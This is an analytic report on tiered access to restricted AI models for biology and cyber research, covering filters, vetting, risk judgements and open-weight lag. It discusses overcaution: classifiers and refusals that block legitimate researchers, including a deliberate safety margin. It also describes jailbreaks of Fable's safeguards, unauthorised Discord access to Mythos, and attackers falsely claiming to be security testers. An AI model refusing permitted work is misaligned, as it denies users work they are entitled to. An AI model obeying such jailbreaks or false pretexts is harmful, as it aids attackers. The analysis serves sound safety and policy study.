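OpenAI approves organisations for GPT-Rosalind, and each organisation then chooses its users. During the American preview, OpenAI used its *Request access* form to ask for research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check. OpenAI kept this basic approach when it ended the preview on 11 September and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

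By November, GPT-Rosalind had two access tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as interpreting procedures and writing scientific code. It uses the GPT-5.5 version of Rosalind, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and requires a further review. It includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use, so a laboratory with access to GPT-Rosalind may not have the strongest version.

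Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan, which doesn't let them build the model into their own software. Approval covers one laboratory or workspace, so colleagues outside it have to apply separately, even if they work at the same university.

### Anthropic's biology filters

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks.

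A narrower filter is hard to build because treatments and weapons can require the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning an attack could describe the work as vaccine or drug research. Anthropic started with a filter that blocked almost everything because waiting for a precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

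In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, in which Fable passes a request to a weaker model, in its tests. If so, most of the requests Fable had been passing on were ones Anthropic was willing to let it answer, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later gave the 85% figure only for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which would make the overall reduction smaller.

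| 2026 | General model | Biology requests it passes on | Model that answers them | Access for vetted biologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Most | Opus 4.8 | Planned |
| 7 August | Fable 5, new classifier | Dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 | Still planned |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Research and development in the life sciences | Opus 5 | First participants using Mythos 5.1 |
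| 10 November | Fable 5.2 | Those that trigger its safeguards | Not named at launch | Applications open for Mythos 5.2 |

The programme for biologists started later than Anthropic had expected. In June the company said that some researchers would be able to join within weeks, but in August its *Claude accelerates protein design* said life-science research was still blocked on Anthropic's most capable model. The first participants joined what is now the Life Sciences Verification Program around the time of the 5.1 release. Anthropic chose them in partnership with the US government, and at first only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

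Anthropic first planned to switch off the biology and chemistry filters for participants. It now gives them biology safeguards "designed for professional research" and leaves all other safeguards unchanged. Laurent (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers covering the same categories of harm as Fable. A vetted biologist therefore has fewer restrictions than the public but doesn't have the unfiltered model that Anthropic uses in its own tests.

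Other users depend on the fallback model, Opus 5. Anthropic considers the switch safe because, it says, Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. But each improvement to Opus also makes it more helpful to malicious users whose requests are switched to it.

### How much better the restricted models are at useful biology

Most of what Anthropic has published about the biological skill of its Mythos models concerns medicine. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's own scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Only a few of the hypotheses had gone on to experiments.

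Tests of protein design are more convincing because laboratories can check the result. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. On three targets, the best designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in earlier public competitions, although for one target an earlier entry aimed at a different part of it had done about as well.

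Anthropic's earlier protein-design results are evidence of ability, but not of a gap between the restricted and general models, because Anthropic got them with a mixture of Mythos and Opus models. When it later compared the models on a 24-hour design task, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The previous restricted model, Mythos 5.1, scored lower than both, at 79.1%.

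For scientific work that doesn't trigger the filters, the two tiers perform nearly the same. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of general scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. Their effect varies by field, and a virologist may lose most of what the newer model could do even if a physicist loses nothing.

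### Anthropic's risk judgements

Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 without safeguards could give a malicious group "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the group couldn't find elsewhere. It is referring to well-resourced groups, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Yet it judged that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

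The two statements are compatible, because a model could save an expert team months of reading without replacing the world-class specialists that CB-2 describes. But models that meet CB-1 and fall short of CB-2 can differ widely in how dangerous they are. Anthropic therefore applied broader safeguards to Mythos 5, which had met CB-1 but not CB-2, than to earlier CB-1 models.

Anthropic also treated Mythos 5.1 as meeting only CB-1, judging it more capable than Mythos 5 but still below CB-2. It based that judgement on evidence much like that for Mythos 5: experts' attempts to get dangerous help, automated tests, and a planning exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as meeting only CB-1 as well. Under the biology thresholds, a general model that anyone can use therefore has the same official rating as a restricted model that only vetted scientists can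 use. The two differ in how much of their ability Anthropic lets people use.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticizes how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests with people, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also appeared to have added no automated test for CB-2 since May.

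The reviewers suspect that one automated test, which involves designing RNA sequences, underestimates the model. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. At the wages the reviewers quote, the human time would cost $300 to $750. Matching the cost may not be the right standard, but a well-funded group could spend far more than $50 on the model and might get a much higher score.

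Outsiders have checked some of this work. Laurent reports that Anthropic gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, an unredacted chemical and biological risk report and 110 pages of supporting material. Such a review can catch poor reasoning or selective quotation, but the reviewers still depend on the developer's experiments. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let third parties test a near-final version for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no comparable outside test for biology or chemistry. The public review calls this "highly concerning", which is a fair criticism given how much depends on a few experts' opinions.

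### Testing what the filters block

Measuring whether a biology model refuses is much easier than measuring how dangerous its answers would be. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for measuring refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 expert-written items that test for two kinds of mistake, answering hazardous questions and refusing harmless ones. Both tests are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the hazardous questions. According to Laurent, SecureBio found that Anthropic's safeguards stopped 94.2% of the hazardous prompts, so about one in 17 got through.

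Refusals also distort tests of biological ability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology benchmarks because they refuse more questions. Overall, scores are trending upwards even when refusals are counted as failures.

Developers' own biology tests also rely heavily on written questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that, in the model cards it reviewed, automatically graded, closed-ended questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These questions are the easiest way to compare models.

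### Leaving data out of specialised models

Chatbots learn mainly from text, while other AI models learn from biological sequences. A DNA model, for example, trains by predicting each letter of a genome from the letters before it, and so learns patterns that help it predict the effect of a mutation or write new sequences. Protein models train in a similar way on sequences of amino acids. Many of these models are open-weight, so filters and vetting offer little protection.

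Some developers therefore leave the most worrying data out of training. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 on genomes from across the tree of life but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Evo 2 is poor at predicting these viruses, as its developers intended. EvolutionaryScale removed certain viral and toxin sequences before training the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

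A filter blocks some of the ways to use an ability, while leaving out training data is meant to stop the model from gaining the ability at all. If this works, a jailbreak can't unlock the ability, but the developer can't switch it on for a vaccine laboratory either. Training Opus 4.7 to be worse at hacking involves the same trade-off. Unlike a filter, data exclusion still offers some protection after someone downloads the weights.

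Someone with a model's weights can train it further on the missing data, which may still be in public databases. In 2025 James Black and colleagues tested this by training Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting other human viruses that it had not seen, and it improved more than a comparison version trained on viruses that infect bacteria. On a separate prediction task related to misuse, it scored only 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is too low to be of much practical use. Boyi Wei and colleagues found that models could quickly recover some excluded knowledge, and that traces of it were present even without further training, perhaps because related organisms share many patterns.

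Data exclusion looks harder to undo in language models. Also in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training several small language models. The models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material, but could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Excluding the data therefore helps less if the model can search the internet.

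General models can also modify specialised ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open-source biology models, including Evo 2, to make them run up to 2.5 times as fast. A general model with that much engineering skill could presumably help a novice retrain a specialised model too, so the general model's safeguards would help prevent misuse of both.

### How biology differs from cybersecurity

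In cybersecurity, there are public scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, which tests the skill that worries people. There appears to be no public equivalent in biology that compares a restricted model and a general one, both with their safeguards off, on a harmful ability. A good test might itself be a guide to misuse. The best available substitute is to compare useful skills in the two fields. Anthropic published scores on these skills for Mythos 5.2 and for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

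| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Reduction in failures with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 85.1% | 82.6% | 14% |
| Finding known software flaws | 89.6% | 81.3% | 44% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios | 76.3% | 67.6% | 27% |

On these tests, the capability gap is smaller in biology than in cybersecurity. But protein design is only one skill, and a model with a small lead at designing medicines could have a much larger lead at something more dangerous.

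Restricted models have far more potential defensive users in cybersecurity than in biology. Almost every organisation with a computer network has a reason to test it by attacking it, whereas far fewer people need help with a dangerous virus in order to protect others. That makes it easier to keep a biology programme small without weakening anyone's defences. But many researchers, especially in molecular design, do harmless work that resembles dangerous work closely enough to trigger a filter. An overly strict biology filter affects them most, and its main harm is slower medical research.

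OpenAI's terms reflect the difference. Security companies can build OpenAI's restricted cyber models into products for their customers, but approved organisations can use GPT-Rosalind only for internal research. A drug company can still use GPT-Rosalind to develop a medicine and sell the medicine without giving anyone else access to the model.

Developers can also divide cyber work more clearly than biology work. Since September, Anthropic has let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, while requests to write exploits still go to an Opus model. This gives the public help with the part of security work that maintainers need most. Biology has no similar dividing line, so Anthropic's biology filters mostly sort requests by subject and by how advanced they are.

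A developer can lift a cyber restriction once defenders have patched their systems, but biology has no such quick fix. Vaccines, treatments and better monitoring can reduce the harm only over years, so a developer that withholds a biological capability has no obvious date on which to release it.

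## What deployment shows about the barrier between access tiers

A developer with two access tiers has to keep the wrong people out of the restricted tier and stop them from getting the same help through the general one. Developers use vetting and account security for the first task and mostly classifiers for the second. Each of these safeguards can block someone with a good reason for a request or let through someone without a good reason.

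### Vetting and account security

At first, Anthropic chose its users one organisation at a time. Project Glasswing started in April with about 40 companies. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. IDM reports that new partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got Mythos Preview.

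Most security professionals don't work for organizations that important. They could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes as free and limited to Opus and Sonnet models. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic expanded the programme and opened Mythos 5's cyber abilities to more defenders through security partners' products.

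In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Volunteers who maintain open-source software and have an ordinary paid subscription can now apply to use a kind of model that only selected organisations could use in April. If approved, they can use it to check whether a flaw is real, but they need a higher tier to develop exploits. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's rules for Daybreak.

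| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check; phishing-resistant sign-in from 15 December; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, exploit development | Organisations | Evidence of past testing work, background checks, company devices; up to 75 users; decision in two weeks or more |
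| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | As for Red Team Access, with managed devices and a joint review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | Organisations and adults applying for themselves | Review of identity, trustworthiness and intended use |
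| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and research with specialised cyber models | Organisations | Further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts API requests only from approved network addresses |

Phishing-resistant sign-in typically relies on a physical key or a registered device, so a criminal can't get in with a password that an employee typed into a fake website. Network restrictions make a stolen access key useless outside the approved network. OpenAI also leaves reduced refusals off after approval until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. These measures protect an honest customer's account from outsiders, but they do little to stop a customer who lied on the application.

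Developers rely on evidence and monitoring to catch dishonest customers. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. These requirements would stop most petty criminals, but a patient, well-funded group could probably meet them. Anthropic's software enforces some of the security rules, such as the ban on long-lived keys, but the company asks customers to attest that they follow others, including background checks.

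Monitoring for patterns of misuse requires the developer to keep records, because a single request may look harmless even when the previous 50 don't. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It says that it doesn't train models on this data and logs every time a person looks at it. The policy is a drawback for customers with confidential code, some of whom have negotiated exemptions.

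### What the classifiers block

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aims to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models can't | Aims to block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
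| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allows many requests, but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Aims to allow everything |

The second category is the main reason to have a restricted tier. Penetration testers do this work every day, and as in the React example, the request alone doesn't show whether the person making it has permission.

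Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", which is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, someone who slightly tricks the classifier may only get a harmless request through. Blocking a harmless request is a mistake from the user's point of view, but Anthropic designed the classifier to do this.

### Legitimate users who get blocked

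Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure covers all sessions, including those for letters, spreadsheets and homework, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt work in security or biology. If one session in 20 involved those fields, the classifiers could interrupt nearly all of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

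Independent tests suggest that how often the safeguards intervene depends heavily on the type of work. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Its combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. The article also reports that Fable's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A drop that large suggests that blocked questions scored zero, because Opus 4.8 would have answered many of them correctly if they had been diverted to it.

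The launch figure also predates a stricter classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. But Pogorelec reports that in early tests, the later Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two fields account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

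Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The fall in blocks can't confirm this, because a filter that missed more hostile requests would also block fewer requests. Testers would need to send both versions the same hostile and harmless requests, as SecureBio did in biology.

Models also refuse requests from vetted users. When OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Red in August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Blue barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most advanced requests, and Blue alone changes nothing for some newer models. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer's organisation also has Red, and GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. Individuals can't currently apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue gets the same refusals from Astra as the public.

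Individual researchers had another reason to complain in late October, when OpenAI told them that from 29 November it would train models on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts, partly to improve its safeguards against misuse. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, notes that Daybreak users must turn on a security setting that also switches off training, and that OpenAI now planned to override that choice. Business customers were exempt. Such sessions can contain unpatched flaws or a client's code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). After an angry response, OpenAI promised a way to opt out. It also said it would end individuals' access to Blue through the API on 20 November, after which their API requests would get the usual refusals.

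OpenAI needs examples of legitimate security work, because a classifier trained without them will keep misclassifying defenders as attackers. But the people who could supply the best examples also have the most to lose if their findings leak, and some said they would leave the programme.

### Why an accurate filter mostly blocks legitimate requests

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are hostile. The filter stops 95 of those and misses five. It also blocks 9,999 legitimate requests, or about 105 for each hostile one it stops.

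In general, if $p$ is the hostile share of requests, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, the number of legitimate requests blocked for each hostile one is

$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{c\,p}.$$

Catching every hostile request would only reduce the number from 105 to 100, while cutting wrongful blocks by 55% without changing the catch rate would reduce it to 47. When hostile requests are this rare, nearly all the improvement for ordinary users must come from fewer wrongful blocks.

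The filter may be worthwhile even if it wrongly blocks about 105 requests for each hostile one it stops. If each wrongful block costs a user $5 in lost time, stopping one hostile request costs about $525. That is less than the average loss prevented, $1,000, if one in every thousand hostile requests would otherwise have led to a $1 million theft. Passing blocked requests to an older model lowers the cost because users still get an answer.

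Vetting changes $p$, the share of requests that are hostile. If only one request in a million from vetted users is hostile, the same filter blocks about 10,500 legitimate requests for each hostile one, wasting roughly $53,000 worth of time. A developer can then reasonably switch the filter off for these users, unless the few hostile ones would do much more damage than an ordinary criminal.

Retained logs let a developer judge an account by more than one request. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is hostile and the filter flags three requests in a row from the same account. If the flags were independent, the chance that the user is hostile would rise to nearly 99%. But they aren't independent, because the filter can repeat the same mistake. A penetration tester, for example, sends requests that look like attacks all day, and the filter will wrongly flag her every time. More monitoring of this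 kind can't show that she is legitimate, so the developer has to find out who she is.

### Unauthorised access and jailbreaks

A few people in a private Discord chat reportedly got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was hosted. The group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

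One member of the group already had a contractor's access, so the group didn't have to fool Anthropic's vetting staff. David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". For example, if each of 3,000 people had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. Anthropic later limited Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation, which reduces the chance to about 7% for a single organisation, but 40 organisations with 75 users each would again have 3,000 users in total.

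Lindner also said that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. The Discord case depended on one contractor's position, so it doesn't establish that China got in, but it makes it hard to argue that a determined intelligence service would have failed.

A jailbreak of the general model would let users avoid vetting. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Before Fable 5's release, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside partner found that Fable answered none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

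These are good results for a public model, but they come from Anthropic's own announcement, and 1,000 hours is only about six months of work for one person, or under three weeks for a team of ten. Publicly known jailbreaks are also the easiest for a developer to prepare for. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and aims to make the search slow and expensive enough that it can catch the person first.

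The developer has removed some of the filters in the restricted tier, so more depends on the model's judgement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, its general model. This helps honest testers, but it also helps anyone who has stolen a tester's account. In *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its restricted model to be more cautious about users' intentions.

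### The June 2026 restrictions

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

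The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

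If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift, even though the filter did fail. This conclusion obviously serves Anthropic's interests, but it had some outside support. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. A government could still reasonably worry that a minor jailbreak might lead to a more serious one.

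In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company also argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, since none of them can prevent every jailbreak.

Access returned in stages.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
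|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The government issues its order, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

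The more dangerous model became available again first. For several days, a power company on the approved list could use it with its cyber filters off, while the public couldn't use Fable, the filtered version. This order makes sense if the government was mainly concerned with who the users were, because officials could approve a list of American companies but couldn't do the same for the public. It is harder to explain as a response to the Amazon report, which was about Fable.

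Anthropic brought Fable back with a new, stricter classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly interrupted more ordinary coding, even though, by Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked.

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, without an export order, and only customers the administration approved could use it. The company said that the model didn't cross OpenAI's risk threshold and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. By August, Sol was OpenAI's general model. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for reviewing the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but described developers' participation as voluntary.

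Developers normally decide who belongs in which tier, but in June the government overruled one developer and persuaded another to let it choose the customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Much the same objection applies when a developer chooses, although a company it rejects can try another developer.

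Nationality is also a poor test of whether someone will misuse a model. Screening by nationality would exclude a Canadian who maintains software that American hospitals use, and admit an American extortionist. Foreign spies could still use an American's account. The government has since taken a more selective role, helping Anthropic review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with its Glasswing partners. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The finding in the Amazon report would presumably have received that rating, if Anthropic's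 account of it is accurate. A shared scale could prevent another shutdown over a trivial finding, but only if someone other than the developer measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

### Attacks with general models

Developers publish reports about attackers they have caught using their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. That November it described a spying campaign by a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, although some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work.

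The spies had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Identity checks are meant to expose this kind of lie, but the general model they used didn't require any. The group also relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone could download, so withholding a model's ability to build new exploits would have done little to stop it. Fable's classifiers might have done more, because Anthropic designed them to cover other stages of an attack too, such as exploring a network and moving between machines.

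OpenAI, by contrast, reported in October 2025 that attackers were mostly using its models to speed up methods they already had, and weren't gaining new offensive abilities. The two companies' accounts are compatible, since an attacker who works ten times as fast can do far more damage with old methods. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers reported the first known case of attackers using AI to build a zero-day exploit, according to Build Fast with AI. This is closer to the danger that restricted cyber tiers address, though we can't tell from one case whether the attackers could have built the exploit without AI.

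Cases like these prove that a kind of misuse is possible and that someone has tried it, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is. Ten reported cases could mean that a developer caught ten attackers out of ten, or ten out of 1,000. A company that improves its monitoring will also report more misuse even if attacks stay the same. The reports also lack a comparison group, which is needed to measure uplift. The criminal with 17 victims might have had five without Claude, or 15.

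The developer also chooses what to publish. Reporting a sophisticated attack can make the model look capable and the company look vigilant, but a company that fears regulation may prefer to say little. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic's November report contained none of the technical traces they needed to check it or look for the same attackers elsewhere. Confirmation from victims or independent investigators would make such reports much stronger evidence.

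An absence of reports also wouldn't mean that a restricted tier was secure. The Discord group used Mythos Preview for about two weeks before the press reported it, and an intelligence service would presumably be more discreet. Developers can monitor only their own services, so their logs won't show an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers.

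## How quickly open-weight models catch up and what public records show

Restricting access to a model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. The delay before this happens, called the lag, limits defenders' head start.

### Measured lags on cyber tests

Testers usually give open and closed models the same tasks, then check how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) does this for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

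AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

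AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Extra runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but they help a lot on tasks it solves occasionally.

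Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) compared its agentic ability to that of the newer Opus 4.8, so a general impression of a model can be a poor guide to its hacking skill. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimates a lag of about 5.7 months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) cites an AISI official's estimate of five to seven months.

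The longest benchmark estimate comes from a November preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, which combines twelve security benchmarks. The researchers took 104 scores that had set a new record among either open or closed models since 2024, and fitted a line of this form:

$$y = a_b + s\,(t - L\,o).$$

Here $y$ is the score on benchmark $b$ of a model released at time $t$, $a_b$ adjusts for how hard the benchmark is, and $s$ is the rate of improvement. $o$ is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one, so $L$ is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. The best-fit lag was 7.6 months, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 10.0.

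| Estimate from | Models | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 4 and 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber tests | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models generally | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | Twelve benchmarks | 7.6 (5.4 to 10.0) |

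The formula uses one rate of improvement and one lag for all twelve benchmarks, so it can't show whether open models catch up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Benchmarks with a maximum score can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because closed models' scores level off near the maximum while open models' scores are still rising.

Every closed model that AISI matched to an open one came out in February 2026 or earlier. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

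### The delay before unattended use on real software

Lbath and colleagues also looked for the first documented cases of models finding flaws in real programs without help, because a benchmark score doesn't establish that this has happened. They rated each system's autonomy separately on four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it (which can include building an exploit), patching it, and checking the patch. The autonomy levels are adapted from those for self-driving cars and depend on how much of the work is left to a person.

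| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0 | The system contributes nothing |
| A1 | It advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | It carries out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | It plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | It completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | It also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods |
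| C0 | Most of its results are wrong, so the autonomy level doesn't count |
| C1 | Most of its results are right |
| C2 | Its results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no expert rate is available |
| C3 | It is as accurate as an expert on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years |

The C levels measure correctness, the share of a system's delivered results that are right. They don't count the flaws a system misses, because nobody knows how many there are in real software. A system that reports five real flaws and overlooks 500 can still get an expert rating.

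Unattended work starts at level A4. For both discovery and validation, open-weight models took about 10 months to reach this level with mostly correct results and about 14 months to reach it with expert accuracy.

| Standard | First system | First open-weight system | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
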